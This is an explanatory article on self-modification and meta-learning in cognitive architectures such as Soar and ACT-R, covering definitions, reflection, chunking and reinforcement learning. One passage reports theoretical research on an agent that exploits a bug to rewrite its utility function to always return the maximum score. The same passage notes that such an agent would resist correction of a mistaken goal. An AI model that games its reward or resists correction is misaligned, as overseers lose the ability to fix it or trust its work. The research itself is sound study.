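# Self-modification and meta-learning in cognitive architectures

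## Cognitive architectures and the parts of them that stay fixed

A cognitive architecture is a general design for an intelligent agent. It specifies which kinds of memory the agent has, what form its knowledge takes, how it chooses its next step and how it learns. It does not specify what the agent knows or which tasks it performs, so the same architecture can be used for a mobile robot, a game character or a tutoring program, each with its own knowledge. The field draws on psychology as much as on computer science. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around three hundred architectures and examined 84 that had a working implementation and at least one practical application.

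A cognitive architecture includes more than a learning algorithm. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, calls it "the task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes, and applies an agent's knowledge". Reinforcement learning, for instance, is an algorithm that uses rewards to adjust estimates of how good each action is. In Soar, it is one of several learning mechanisms and works alongside several memories and a decision procedure.

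A trained model, such as an image classifier or a large language model, is a large set of numbers, produced by a learning algorithm, that turn an input into an output. Unlike a cognitive architecture, it has by itself no separate store of experiences and no fixed procedure for choosing among actions. Engineers can build these around the model. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes one way to do this, with Soar as a canonical example of the older designs. (Machine-learning researchers also use "architecture" in a narrower sense, for the layout of a neural network's layers.) Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey because they judged that the systems of 2016 did not amount to a unified framework.

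### Memories, rules and the processing cycle

An office delivery robot's working memory holds what matters at the moment: where it is, which parcel it is carrying, the closed door ahead and the goal of reaching room 12. Designers usually divide long-term memory, which holds what persists, into procedural memory for skills, semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for particular past experiences.

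Skills often take the form of production rules, which pair a condition with an action. An example is "if the goal is to reach a room and the corridor ahead is clear, propose moving forward." The condition tests the contents of working memory, and the action changes those contents or sends a command to another part of the system.

An architecture runs by repeating a processing cycle. In Soar, each cycle begins when new data from the senses enter working memory. All the rules whose conditions match then fire in parallel. Some add conclusions, for example that a door is close enough to push. Others propose operators, which are Soar's units of action, and still others express preferences among the proposals. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules carry out that operator, commands go to the motors, and the cycle starts again.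 When researchers use such a system to model people, each operator selection represents roughly 50 milliseconds of human thought.

Designs vary a good deal within this outline. ACT-R, a long-running architecture built mainly to model human behaviour, confines working memory to a fixed set of small buffers, while Soar lets it grow without limit. LIDA drops items from working memory after tens of seconds. NARS represents all its empirical knowledge as sentences in a single formal language, without separate stores for facts, skills and episodes.

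Knowledge in these memories can be symbolic or sub-symbolic. Symbolic knowledge consists of explicit tokens, such as "door" and "closed", which rules can combine and a person can read. Sub-symbolic knowledge consists of numbers that mean little individually, usually the weights of a neural network. Most architectures in the survey mix the two, but researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. Kotseruba and Tsotsos, for example, class Soar as a hybrid, though Soar's own developers do not use that label. The choice matters for a system that examines itself, because one rule could in principle inspect another, while knowledge spread across a network is hard to read even for the people who built it.

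### What learning changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose the delivery robot discovers a shortcut through the loading bay and uses it from then on. It has learned a new route, but nothing else about it has changed. Now suppose it starts cutting trips into segments that it can recombine, whereas before it stored each trip whole and replayed it. This is a deeper change because it alters how the robot learns routes, and so affects every route it learns afterwards.

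An agent's architecture is the set of mechanisms that its designers built to process whatever it learns. Its content is the knowledge, rules and skills that those mechanisms store and use. The shortcut in the example is content, while the procedure that turns trips into stored routes is, in most designs, part of the architecture.

The best-known cognitive architectures strictly separate what learning can change from what stays fixed. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, writes that the modules of both architectures and the connections between them are "fixed and cannot be modified by learning". Every Soar agent runs on the same underlying program, written in C and C++, and people develop agents by writing rules, never by changing that code. Yuan, Zeng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, automate the rule-writing by using language models to turn plain English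 into Soar rules, but the rules still run on what the paper calls Soar's "fixed computational mechanisms".

In this section, a part of an architecture is fixed if the running agent cannot change it, even if people can. Soar's developers have added reinforcement learning, semantic and episodic memory, and a system for spatial and visual reasoning since its first version, and ACT-R researchers often give an agent extra modules to suit its task.

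ACT-R and Soar also attach numerical values to stored items. These values fit neither the everyday idea of knowledge nor the idea of machinery, and they help decide what memory retrieves. The most common is activation, which reflects how recently and how often the agent has used an item, and so how likely the item is to be useful again. The architecture updates the values automatically, and the agent's rules can neither read nor set them; Laird describes a "wall" between the rules and the values. The agent can only act on the values indirectly, influencing them by rehearsing a fact or estimating them by timing how long a retrieval takes. Its behaviour can therefore change a great deal with experience while the formulas that update the values stay as the programmers wrote them.

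Designers fix much of an architecture to give the agent enough structure for coherent, purposeful behaviour. Laird describes their problem as balancing this structure with enough flexibility for the agent to adapt to its tasks. Researchers who study people have another reason to keep the architecture fixed, because they treat it as a theory of the mind in the form of software, and a theory would be very hard to test if its mechanisms changed from one experiment to the next.

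The distinction between what a system learns and how it learns is clearer in some architectures than in others. If a system stores its method of learning routes alongside the routes themselves, and can edit both, then changing the stored content can also change how it learns. Some designers build systems this way on purpose.

### Six architectures and their aims

Six architectures cover most of the range, from designs that learn only new content to designs that rewrite their own programs.

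**Soar** is the oldest of these architectures. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). They wanted an architecture that could handle many tasks by many methods, and the Soar project now states its goal as supporting "the complete suite of cognitive capabilities used by humans". Development continues, with release 9.6.3 available on the Soar home page and an update on the program given at the 45th Soar workshop (2025). Soar's *Publications* lists a 2026 paper by Laird, Christian Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Andrea Stocco on adding metacognition to the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract account of the mind based on similarities between Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma.

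Current activity is harder to establish for the other five. The survey counted 49 of its 84 architectures as active, but it judged this by publications and code updates around 2016, so the figure does not show how many are active now.

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun began **CLARION** in the 1990s to model the human mind, particularly how skills that people cannot put into words interact with knowledge they can state. Each kind of memory in CLARION has an implicit part, made of neural networks, and an explicit part, made of symbols. Sun and colleagues have tested it against psychological data on subjects including performance under pressure and people's confidence in their own memory, and they were still publishing on it in 2022.

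Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis developed **LIDA** in the 2000s. LIDA implements Global Workspace Theory, a psychological theory in which many processes compete for attention and the winner's content becomes available to the others. It is a model of mind, but its developers also explicitly pursue general machine intelligence. Papers on its learning mechanisms appeared as late as 2021.

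**NARS**, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a project that Pei Wang started in the 1990s. It aims for general intelligence in a system that never has enough knowledge or computing time, a condition Wang regards as normal. NARS keeps revising its conclusions as evidence comes in, and it does not try to reproduce the particular ways people reason. Wang and others have released open-source versions.

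**Ikon Flux**, which Eric Nivel presented in 2007, aims at machines that extend and rewrite their own programs while they run. In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Thórisson and Helgasson (2012) wrote that it "departs rather radically from all the other approaches" they reviewed. Thórisson had a stake in that judgment, since he worked with Nivel in the early 2010s on its successor, **AERA** (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). AERA, whose code is open source, was meant to learn complex tasks by observing them, starting with very little knowledge.

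CLARION is designed to model the human mind, while NARS, Ikon Flux and AERA are designed for general machine intelligence and draw little on psychology. Soar and LIDA serve both purposes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list Soar among the few architectures that explicitly pursue artificial general intelligence and also among those that try to model human reasoning.

### How common self-monitoring is

A system needs some access to what it is doing to change itself sensibly. Researchers usually call this metacognition, meaning that the system monitors its own processing and reasons about what it finds. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that about a third of the 84 architectures they reviewed support metacognition in decision-making or learning, and that nearly all of these are symbolic or hybrid designs with a large symbolic part. Nineteen of the 84 have no learning of any kind.

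These systems often monitor fairly simple things, such as free computing resources, their confidence in an answer, or the steps they took on earlier problems. A record of a system's own processing is called an execution trace. A system that detects a shortage of resources may change the order of its tasks. Metacat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters, can detect from its trace that it keeps arriving at the same wrong idea. It then suppresses that idea for a while so that it can try others. Kotseruba and Tsotsos add that researchers have shown metacognition to be useful only in limited domains.

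A stricter count supports the same conclusion. By mid-2024 the literature described 35 architectures that store episodes of their own reasoning and use them while running. This count covers a wider pool of systems than the survey and has a narrower requirement, so the two figures don't conflict. Over half of the 35 place the monitoring on a separate level above ordinary reasoning. Nearly a fifth use the same mechanisms for both, which is also Laird's stated policy for Soar.

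There is little evidence that the records help. Developers have published quantitative tests of the same agent with and without the records for only six of the 35 architectures, about 17 percent. Five of the six did better with them. In one comparison, a tutoring program found a valid teaching resource 98 percent of the time with its trace switched on and 71 percent with it off. The exception was ACT-R, whose version of the technique generally worsened performance on one problem-solving task and helped only when the experimenters randomised the problem or made it smaller. Nobody has tested two of the architectures against each other. The test worlds were also small. One agent tended plants on a ten-by-ten board, and in the only experiment with a physical robot, the robot played games about as complex as tic-tac-toe.

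The delivery robot would need more than monitoring. It could detect that its stored routes keep failing and still be unable to change how it stores them. Meta-learning is the ability to improve how a system learns, as distinct from learning more, and Thórisson and Helgasson found it in few implemented architectures.

The six designs differ sharply in which parts they leave open to change, and their designers' stated aims do not explain the differences. Soar and Ikon Flux are both meant to achieve general intelligence, yet Soar's builders keep its learning mechanisms out of the agent's reach, while Nivel set out to make nearly all of Ikon Flux open to revision. CLARION and LIDA both model the human mind, and both allow some of their settings to change during operation. NARS uses a fixed logic to assemble procedures that no programmer wrote.

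## What counts as a system modifying itself

Whether NARS modifies itself when it assembles a new procedure depends on the definition of self-modification. It helps to distinguish four abilities that people often treat as one.

Self-inspection is a system's access to records or descriptions of its own operation. The delivery robot has this ability if it can look up which of its stored routes failed last week, even if it never acts on what it finds.

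In runtime parameter adjustment, a running system changes numerical settings, or switches between methods it already has, while its components stay the same. The robot might lower its top speed after several near-collisions, or change from a thorough route planner to a quick one when its battery runs low. In structural self-modification, the system adds, removes or rewrites the components or control rules that produce its behaviour. The robot would do this if it wrote a new planner and replaced the old ones with it.

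Software engineers make a similar distinction between tuning a program's variables and replacing its algorithms or structural components while it runs (McKinley, Sadjadi and colleagues, 2004, *Composing adaptive software*). Replacing them lets the program adopt algorithms for problems that nobody foresaw during development, whereas tuning can only change the settings that a designer provided.

Either kind of change can produce meta-learning, an improvement in how the system learns. The robot might learn routes faster after raising one number that controls how much each trip counts, or after rewriting the procedure that turns trips into routes. A new planner may change how the robot drives without changing how it learns.

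### Two meanings of meta-learning

Machine-learning researchers use "meta-learning" to mean a way of training models. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain it using a collection of animal photographs with only ten labelled images per species. The eight used for training are too few for an ordinary classifier to learn from scratch. But telling cats from horses takes much the same skills as telling cats from dogs, so engineers can train a model on many small tasks like these and have it apply what they share to a new one.

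The training runs in two loops. For each task, an inner loop starts from shared knowledge, written φ, and adapts it to a few examples, producing task-specific parameters θ′. An outer loop then tests θ′ on images that the inner loop did not use and adjusts φ to minimize the average test error across all tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the outer loop adjusts the settings of the training algorithm itself.

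When the engineers test the finished model on new tasks, only θ adapts. φ stays fixed, so the model learns quickly but its way of learning no longer changes. In research on cognitive architectures, by contrast, meta-learning usually means that the agent improves its own way of learning while it operates.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, make a related distinction for agents built on language models. They call the control of learning intrinsic if the agent exercises it and extrinsic if a fixed, human-designed mechanism does. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, mixes the two. It chooses its next tasks and stores new skills as code, but it acquires every skill through the same loop, which it cannot revise. Liu and van der Schaar found that existing self-improving agents relied mostly on extrinsic control. They concede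 that people program every agent initially, so they consider only who makes the decisions once learning is under way.

Some recent systems fit both meanings. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes a design for improving an agent's harness, which is the code and instructions around its language model. An inner loop improves the harness for one task, and an outer loop rewrites the blueprint that governs those improvements so that later ones come faster. The training and test tasks follow the machine-learning pattern, but the outer loop changes a procedure for improving. Whether the agent is improving its own learning depends on whether the outer loop is part of the agent.

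### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, gives the most detailed recent scheme for classifying such cases. It divides a system's organisation at any moment into functional rules, modification mechanisms and evaluation criteria. A functional rule is any stable structure that shapes what the system does, including the weights of a neural network. In the delivery robot, a stored route is a rule, the procedure that turns trips into routes is a mechanism, and "shorter trips are better" is the criterion for deciding which routes to keep.

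Koch then defines four regimes by the deepest part of the system that a change reaches. In the fixed regime, the system acts without changing its organisation. The robot's position changes as it drives, but this is only a change of state.

In the local regime, the system changes its lowest-level rules while the mechanism and the criterion stay fixed. Koch's example is the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which V is the strength of an animal's association between a signal and an outcome. Each pairing changes V according to a fixed equation, ΔV = αβ(λ − V), where λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support and α and β set how fast V approaches λ.

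The structural regime begins when the system changes a control rule or a modification mechanism. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, for instance, people sort cards by colour until feedback shows that colour no longer works. Switching to another sorting rule changes how they respond to every card, which goes further than weakening one association. In the evaluative regime, the system changes the criterion itself, and Koch knows of no uncontroversial artificial example of this.

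Depth matters because the damage from a deeper change spreads further. A bad change to a local rule may remove one skill, while a bad change to the mechanism can leave the system unable to detect and repair later mistakes. A small change can also be deep. A learning rate is a single parameter, but it belongs to the mechanism, so a system that resets its own learning rate has entered the structural regime.

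Whether a system counts as modifying itself also depends on the period under study. When someone pulls a hand away from a hot pan, the reflex stays the same, but researchers have changed spinal reflexes through conditioning over longer periods.

### Self-descriptions with a causal role

Koch treats a system's knowledge of its own changes separately from the depth of those changes. A change is reflexive if the system represents what it is changing, or how, and that representation helps to select or carry out the change; otherwise the change is blind. A system could rewrite its learning mechanism blindly, and a system with a detailed description of itself might never use it.

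The condition that a self-description must have effects comes from research on programming languages in the 1980s. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Smith compares a self-description without effects to a drunk's lecture on the evils of drink, when the drunk fails to see that the lecture applies to him. Smith also describes a canoeist who capsizes and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs an accurate description of what they were doing when they capsized, and their conclusions have to change how they paddle afterwards. Smith concludes that the causal connection between a process and its description must run both ways.

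Lisp programmers had long written interpreters for Lisp in Lisp itself. Such an interpreter describes how the language works, but it has no causal link to the computation running underneath it. Smith's dialect, 3-Lisp, adds that link. It is designed as a tower of interpreters, each running the one below. A program can call a "reflective procedure", which runs one level up and receives the details of the call, the current values of the variables and a representation of what the computation was about to do next. The procedure can alter any of these, and the computation resumes with the changes. If the procedure discards the representation of what comes next, for example, the program stops. The tower is infinite in theory, but a computer can run it because only a few of its levels contain anything new.

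*Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (Maes, 1987) extended the idea to any kind of program. Its starting example is a program that steers a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the program's record of the arm's position changes, and if the program changes the record, the arm moves. A reflective system has the same two-way link between itself and its record of itself.

This definition covers far more than self-modification. For example, a rule that prints the names of other rules as they fire performs reflective computation. Maes also lists Soar as a reflective architecture, since its rules can respond to facts about its own reasoning, such as having reached an impasse. This is compatible with Laird's account of Soar's fixed modules, because the rules can redirect the reasoning in progress without rewriting the procedure that runs them.

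The easiest way to keep a self-description accurate is to make it the code that runs the system. Maes calls this procedural reflection. The same code then has to run efficiently and be easy to reason about, and these demands often conflict. In declarative reflection, the description is a set of statements about the system, for instance that it must answer within a time limit, and the interpreter has to find a way to satisfy them. Maes considered it an open question how far such a system could be built.

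An outsider's access to a system is different from the system's access to itself. An engineer can read and edit every weight in a neural network while the network represents none of them. People can describe their goals and strategies fairly well, though not always accurately, but have almost no access to the underlying neural processes. Koch therefore warns against comparing what a person can report about themselves with what an engineer can read from a machine. Even when a researcher recovers a fact about a model's processing from its internal activity, this does not show that the model uses that information.

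### Self-programming and the problem of infrastructure

*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) defines a different kind of change, called self-programming. Given a goal, a system combines actions from a finite basic set into a program that it expects to reach the goal. Designers supply the principles of composition in advance, and the system settles the details at run time from its own experience.

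They distinguish three levels. At level one, the system composes programs only from the actions it was given. The delivery robot might combine "drive forward", "call the lift" and "wait" into a procedure for reaching another floor. At level two, the system can also create new basic actions, and at level three it can change the principles by which it composes programs and creates actions. A level-three system might replace some of the programs its designers wrote. More levels make a system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse. The chain of programs changing other programs has to end somewhere, because some program controls every change.

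This definition is broad. It covers searching for a plan, learning a policy by reinforcement, and chunking, the process by which Soar adds new production rules. It excludes learning that only adjusts the parameters of an existing program. It also excludes software that generates code from a full specification, since that is closer to compiling, and robots whose behaviour emerges from fixed responses to triggers, since they store no reusable program. Nivel and Wang, two of the four authors, had an interest in a definition that includes their own systems, Ikon Flux and NARS. The four write that a self-programming system without good principles to guide it may well do worse than an ordinary one, because it has more ways to go wrong.

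In *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, Goertzel doubts that self-programming can be cleanly separated from learning. Goertzel imagines a system A with only a simple operating layer, on which ten cognitive processes run as learned content, and a system B with the same ten processes built into its infrastructure. If both systems make the same improvement to one of these processes, B has reprogrammed itself, while A has only learned something. The problem arises in OpenCog, Goertzel's own architecture, where developers can write a reasoning process either in C++ or in a form that the system stores as knowledge. Goertzel sees no fundamental difference between the system rewriting the C++ version and rewriting the stored one.

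Goertzel therefore makes self-programming a matter of degree. For a feature x of a system over a period T:

self-programming(x; T) = amount of learning about x × intelligence-criticality of x

A feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help predict changes in the system's intelligence. The formula no longer depends on where a designer drew the line, but applying it requires a measure of general intelligence, and Goertzel says the formal definition he relies on is not a practical test. The formula could also give a robot that learns to read door signs a higher score than one that rewrites a planner it seldom uses. Goertzel's definition is a poor guide to risk because it counts only changes that increase intelligence, which excludes a system that rewrites itself and gets worse.

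The objection still applies to any comparison of architectures. Saying that Soar cannot change its architecture but Ikon Flux can is informative only with an account of what each designer built in and what each left to the system.

### Hard cases and the system boundary

A change is self-modification only if the system's own operation produces it, so whether a change qualifies depends on what one counts as the system. Koch insists on stating the system's boundary and keeping it fixed throughout an analysis. Widening the boundary changes what is being studied, but does not make the original system more able to change itself.

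The table applies both schemes to some borderline cases. Koch discusses gradient descent, language models and architecture search. The remaining entries follow from the definitions.

| Case | Inside the boundary | Koch's regime | Level of self-programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Sensor, switch, set temperature | Fixed | None |
| Gradient descent | The model alone | None: an outside process modifies it | None |
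| Gradient descent | The model and its optimizer | Local | None |
| Language model in a conversation | The model and the conversation | Fixed or local | One, if it composes a procedure and follows it |
| Architecture search | The network alone | None: an outside process modifies it | None |
| Architecture search | The network and the search controller | Structural | Arguably one |
| Planner that composes a new plan | The whole planner | Fixed, or local if it keeps the plan | One |

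A thermostat changes its state but not its organisation when it turns the heating on or off. When someone turns the dial, the change comes from outside. A thermostat that learns how early to start heating a room is in the local regime, because it changes a number that affects its later behaviour.

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The optimizer is the program that calculates and applies these adjustments. A network that engineers train and then release has not modified itself. A system that contains and runs its own optimizer does modify its local rules, though it does so blindly unless it also represents what it is changing.

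A language model usually keeps the same weights throughout a conversation, even when it seems to learn from the user's examples. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe such models as largely static after deployment, with in-context learning as their only adaptable component. The model is in the fixed regime if the text of the conversation counts only as part of its state, and in the local regime if the pattern of behaviour set up by the examples counts as a temporary rule. In both cases, the process that turns examples into behaviour stays the same.

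In architecture search, a controller program tries out different layouts for a neural network. A controller that runs as a separate service modifies the network from outside. If the controller, the network and whatever triggers the search all belong to one system, Koch accepts that the system may be modifying its own structure.

The two schemes give different results because Koch classifies a change by its target, while Thórisson and colleagues ask whether the system has composed a program. An optimizer can change millions of weights without composing a program, and a planner can compose a long program, carry it out and forget it without changing its own organisation. In architecture search, even a controller inside the boundary may do no more than combine layers from a fixed menu by a fixed procedure. That looks like level one of self-programming, although the resulting change is structural.

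Thórisson and colleagues count a policy learned by reinforcement as a self-made program, and Koch treats learning one as changing a local rule. But Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) say in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, does not modify its policy at all. They define a policy as a function from the agent's entire history to its next action, so a single policy already includes everything the agent will learn from that history. Under a broad enough description, any amount of ordinary learning can count as the operation of one fixed rule.

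In some recent neural networks, the boundary between rule and mechanism is hard to find. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a network and its optimizer are the same kind of thing at different levels, since each compresses a stream of data into its own memory. They present a model that learns its own update algorithm. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts this design to images, describes five linked memories. Some hold or represent content, and others set the learning rate and how much the system retains, so the content and the learning rule change together. By Koch's definitions this is a structural change, and probably a blind one. Unrestricted updates made the vision system unstable, so its developers had to control the size of each step.

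### Telling a new skill from a new way of learning

Behaviour alone does not show which part of a system has changed. If the delivery robot starts finishing its rounds in half the time, it may have found better routes or a better way of finding routes. Koch proposes a transfer test to distinguish the two. A local change should alter what the system has learned but leave how it learns mostly the same, whereas a structural change should alter the pattern of learning across several tasks.

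To apply this to the robot, an experimenter could save a copy of it before the change, then put both versions in several unfamiliar buildings and record how many trips each needs to find good routes. If both improve at the same pace, the robot had probably only learned its way around the old building. If the newer version improves faster in one building after another, its procedure for learning has probably changed.

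The comparison has to control for knowledge, which can also speed up learning. A robot that already knows how lifts work will master a new tower block sooner, even with the same learning procedure. The new buildings should therefore share as little as possible with the old one, or both versions should start with the same stored knowledge. The test must also compare the same system at two times, because a model meta-trained by engineers may learn faster than an ordinary model on every task and still have a fixed way of learning.

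A second test, of self-knowledge, separately measures what a system represents about itself, what it can change, and whether the representation affects the change. For example, an experimenter could alter the robot's record of its failed routes and see whether the robot then revises its routes differently. Koch proposes these tests but reports no experiments that use them.

### Judging a change to the criterion

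Suppose the delivery robot considers replacing "shorter trips are better" with "smoother trips are better". If it judges the proposal by trip length, it is using the old criterion to decide whether to adopt the new one. If it judges by something else, such as how many parcels arrive undamaged, that is a further criterion, and its origin and relation to the old one need explaining. Koch calls this the evaluative lock. A criterion can still change, but each decision to change one relies on some standard that stays fixed during the decision. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps or rejects its new versions by standards that come from outside it.

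Everitt and colleagues mathematically analyzed an ideally rational agent that can change its own utility function, the formula that scores how good an outcome is. Each action the agent takes affects the world and also selects its next utility function. They illustrate the danger with an agent that earns rewards for playing chess through a text interface. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score, and once it does, it has no reason to play well.

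Whether the agent exploits the bug depends on how it values the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future event by the utility function it will have at that time, so it gains by adopting a utility function that is always satisfied. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts its future actions as if it could not change itself. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts how its altered self would act. It does not exploit the chess bug because an agent that is always satisfied would win fewer games.

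Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it switches to will also be optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion and notes that it agrees with Jürgen Schmidhuber's analysis of the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. These results apply to perfect reasoners that know exactly what each modification will do, a condition that no working cognitive architecture meets. Keeping the original utility function also means that a realistic agent would resist correction if its designers had given it the wrong one.

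## Self-inspection with a fixed learning mechanism: Soar

A Soar agent can detect that it does not know what to do, reason about the problem and store its conclusion as a new rule. It has no access to the procedures that select its actions or write its rules, so it can store what it works out about itself only through a learning mechanism that it cannot change.

### One decision, step by step

Laird divides Soar's processing cycle into five phases: input, elaboration, operator selection, application and output. If the delivery robot ran on Soar and had reached a junction with a parcel for room 12, the input phase would bring in data from its senses and anything it had just retrieved from long-term memory.

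In the elaboration phase, rules propose two operators, "go to the east corridor" and "go to the loading bay", and evaluation rules add preferences about them. A preference can rank one operator above another, mark an operator as best, worst or unacceptable, or give it a number that estimates future reward. Everything that rules add in this phase is provisional. If someone parks a trolley across the corridor, the rule that proposed going there no longer matches, and the architecture withdraws the proposal.

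The decision procedure then filters the candidates by one type of preference after another until a single operator remains. Rules then apply this operator, and the changes they make persist after the rules stop matching, unlike the additions made during elaboration. Soar sends any motor commands at the end of the cycle.

Soar keeps the knowledge for proposing, evaluating and applying an operator in separate rules. An agent can therefore have one kind and lack another, and the decision procedure fails differently depending on which is missing.

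### Impasses and substates

An impasse occurs when the decision procedure cannot select a new operator. The robot might have no proposals at all, or two proposals and no preferences that settle the choice. It might also have selected an operator, such as "deliver the parcel", that stays selected cycle after cycle because no rule carries it out. (Sometimes this is harmless, as when the robot is waiting for a lift.)

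When its knowledge runs out, Soar creates a substate instead of choosing at random or stopping, as many AI systems do. The substate is a new region of working memory that records the type of impasse and links to the state in which the impasse arose. The agent then works on the impasse as a problem, with the same rules and decision procedure it uses for everything else. If the robot cannot choose between the corridor and the loading bay, it can imagine taking each route and compare the outcomes, search its memory, or ask a person.

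The substate has its own preferences, so the robot can select an imagined move without affecting the real decision. Motor commands still have to go through the top state, where the agent's other reasoning can monitor them. If the agent gets stuck in the substate too, the architecture creates another substate below it. When a decision becomes possible higher up, for example because someone has blocked the loading bay and only one proposal is left, the impasse ends and the architecture deletes the substate.

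Laird cites *Meta-levels in Soar*, a 1986 workshop paper by Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell, for this account of substates. An impasse automatically moves the agent from fast rule-matching to slower, reflective reasoning, so Soar needs no separate module for reasoning about itself. CLARION has such a module, as does MIDCA, an architecture built around metacognition.

Maes counts Soar as reflective because its rules can respond to impasses, but a substate describes little of the agent's processing. After a tie, it identifies the competing operators but not why no rule favoured either. The agent cannot look up the reason because, as *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) explains, Soar stores rules as compiled code that the agent can run but not read. The robot can detect that it has no way to choose between two routes,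 but it cannot search its rules to find what is missing.

Laird rates Soar's metacognition as only "partial". Substates help an agent reason about its actions, but it needs extra rules to reason about its own knowledge, and most Soar agents lack them. Soar agents also have no explicit representation of themselves. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan et al., 2025) calls a system metacognitive if it uses a model of itself when it interacts with itself, and accepts even statistics about the system's behaviour as a model. A substate probably qualifies as such a model, though it represents one failed decision rather than the whole agent.

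### From an impasse to a new rule

Chunking turns the outcome of a substate into a production rule. Suppose that when the robot reaches the junction, its main state contains these items:

- A: the goal is to reach room 12
- B: the east corridor adjoins room 12
- C: "go to the east corridor" is a candidate
- D: "go to the loading bay" is a candidate
- E: the parcel weighs two kilograms

No evaluation rule applies, so the two candidates tie and the architecture creates a substate. There, one rule uses C to simulate the robot in the east corridor (F), and another uses D to simulate it in the loading bay (G). A third rule derives from A, B and F that the corridor leaves the robot one step from its goal (H). A fourth uses H to mark "go to the east corridor" as the best operator (J). Since J affects the choice in the main state, it counts as a result of the substate.

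Chunking starts as soon as J appears. It works backwards through the record of rules that fired, in the way that Tambe and colleagues illustrate with a similar diagram. J came from H, and H came from A, B and F. A and B belong to the main state, so they become conditions of the new rule. F exists only in the substate, so chunking goes back another step and finds C, which also belongs to the main state. D, E and G contributed nothing to J and drop out. The result is:

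A & B & C → J

Chunking then replaces the specific places with variables where the original rules allow it. The finished chunk is roughly "if the goal is to reach a room, and a candidate operator leads to a place that adjoins that room, mark the operator as best." At the next junction of this kind, the chunk fires during elaboration, so the tie does not arise. In some agents, one chunk replaces hundreds of rule firings.

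The same procedure can produce rules that propose or apply operators, depending on the impasse. The procedure never edits or deletes an existing rule. An agent that has learned a bad rule can only counteract it, for instance by learning another rule that rejects the operator the bad one recommends. Soar has a separate mechanism that forgets learned rules the agent rarely uses.

In Koch's scheme, chunking is a local change because it adds rules without changing the procedure that makes them. Chunks reduce later opportunities to learn, though, because chunking works only on the results of substates, and a chunk that prevents an impasse also prevents the substate that would have followed.

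ACT-R has a more gradual counterpart to chunking, which merges two rules that fire in succession. The merged rule starts with a low utility, a number that influences which rule ACT-R selects, so ACT-R has to learn the same rule repeatedly before using it in place of the original pair. Soar uses a chunk after learning it once. A Soar agent cannot change this itself, but Laird reports that researchers had to modify Soar to require several repetitions in order to model human learning closely.

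### Tuning choices by reward

Chunking stores what an agent has worked out by reasoning, while reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's choices according to how well they turn out. Reinforcement learning updates rules that give a proposed operator a numerical preference. An operator's preferences add up to its Q-value, Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward from choosing operator a in situation s.

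After each choice, Soar compares the old estimate with what happened next. Its default method, called Sarsa, calculates the correction as follows:

δ = α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the operator it chooses next. The discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the outcome is better than estimated, δ is positive and the Q-value rises.

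*Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, gives an example with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. Two rules assign an operator the values 2.3 and −1, which add up to a Q-value of 1.3. The agent selects the operator, receives a reward of 1 and next chooses an operator with a Q-value of 0.5. The correction is 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045. Soar divides this equally between the two rules, whose values become 2.3225 and −0.9775.

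Soar uses numerical preferences only when the other preferences fail to settle a decision. A programmer can therefore write a rule that rejects any move into an obstacle, and no amount of reward will make the robot choose such a move. Chunking can also create a rule with a numerical preference based on an estimate the agent reached by reasoning, and reinforcement learning can then tune that preference.

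Laird describes the learning and discount rates as fixed when the agent starts. The reward is easier to change because rules produce it. Soar calculates the reward by adding up the numbers that rules place in a designated part of working memory, which the environment cannot write to directly. In Koch's terms, part of the evaluation criterion is content. Chunking can learn any type of rule, so an agent could in principle acquire a new source of reward, although the formula that uses the reward would stay the same. In practice, the usual difficulty is that an unfamiliar task may need reward rules the agent does not have.

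By default, the agent does not even decide whether to learn. Chunking is off until someone enables it, and Soar's command reference lists reinforcement learning as off too.

### What the agent's rules can read and change

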